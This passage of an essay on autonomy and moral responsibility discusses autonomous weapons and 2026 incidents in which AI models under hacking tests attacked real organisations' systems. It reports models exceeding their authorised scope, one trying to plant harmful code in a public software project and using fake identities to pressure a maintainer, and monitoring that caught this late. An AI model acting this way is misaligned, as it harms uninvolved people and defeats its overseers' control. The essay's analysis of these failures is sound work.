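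The debate in Geneva is mostly about engineering autonomy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as able to select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Existing humanitarian law still requires the parties to a conflict, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. An army that cannot predict what its weapon will hit therefore has a reason not to launch it, and calling the weapon autonomous does not transfer the army's duties to it.

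### AI models that entered real systems

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its own Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each one, testers asked a model to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. They told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected, and it attacked real systems.

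The models chose each step without a person's guidance for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Anthropic found that they had been reckless in pursuing the task and biased in interpreting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had any goal beyond the one they were given. One model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

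The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. In the most serious one, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

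These models had engineering autonomy because nobody was steering them during the runs. Nobody was watching closely enough to steer them, either. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the models had begun to act, and it took about an hour to stop the tests. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said a lack of monitoring was the common failure in these and other recent incidents.

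The models broke rules, but they were still trying to retrieve the secret information, as assigned. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence with a hard task, and sometimes to faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules. "Went rogue" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the models had abandoned their assignments for aims of their own, which would be some evidence of full autonomy.

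Training may have given the models a lasting drive to finish whatever task they have, regardless of who gets hurt. No one would have wanted such a drive, and it would help explain why the models went so far. Even with this drive, a model would not be fully autonomous unless it could question the drive and give it up for a reason. We cannot tell whether the models could do this from the absence of other goals in their records.

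A follow-up investigation, which AISI (2026) summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, suggests that Mythos 5's judgments had limited influence on what it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, the model answered more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often as before when left to continue the task. Only an explicit note telling it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

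By List's tests for causal control, the model's judgment that the attack was harmful did not make the difference to its actions. This counts against treating it as an agent that governs itself by its own reasons, though not conclusively. People also do things they know are wrong, and we often blame them more for it because we think they could have acted on their better judgment. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 could have done so. In Anthropic's replay of a different incident, the model stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

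These models acted autonomously only in the engineers' sense, so their autonomy is no reason to hold them, rather than the people involved, responsible for what happened.

There were many human decisions to examine. An outside company built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, and a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic trained the models, and its checks before release had not shown that they could behave this badly. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, but it also says the models should behave well even when other safeguards fail. AISI admits that it chose to allow internet access, had no monitoring designed for the test, and had not specifically told the models to leave real people alone.

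How much blame these people deserve depends partly on what they could have foreseen. AISI says its set-up was common practice and that it had not expected behaviour this severe. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Anyone who runs a similar test now has a weaker defence, because the published reports describe what can go wrong.
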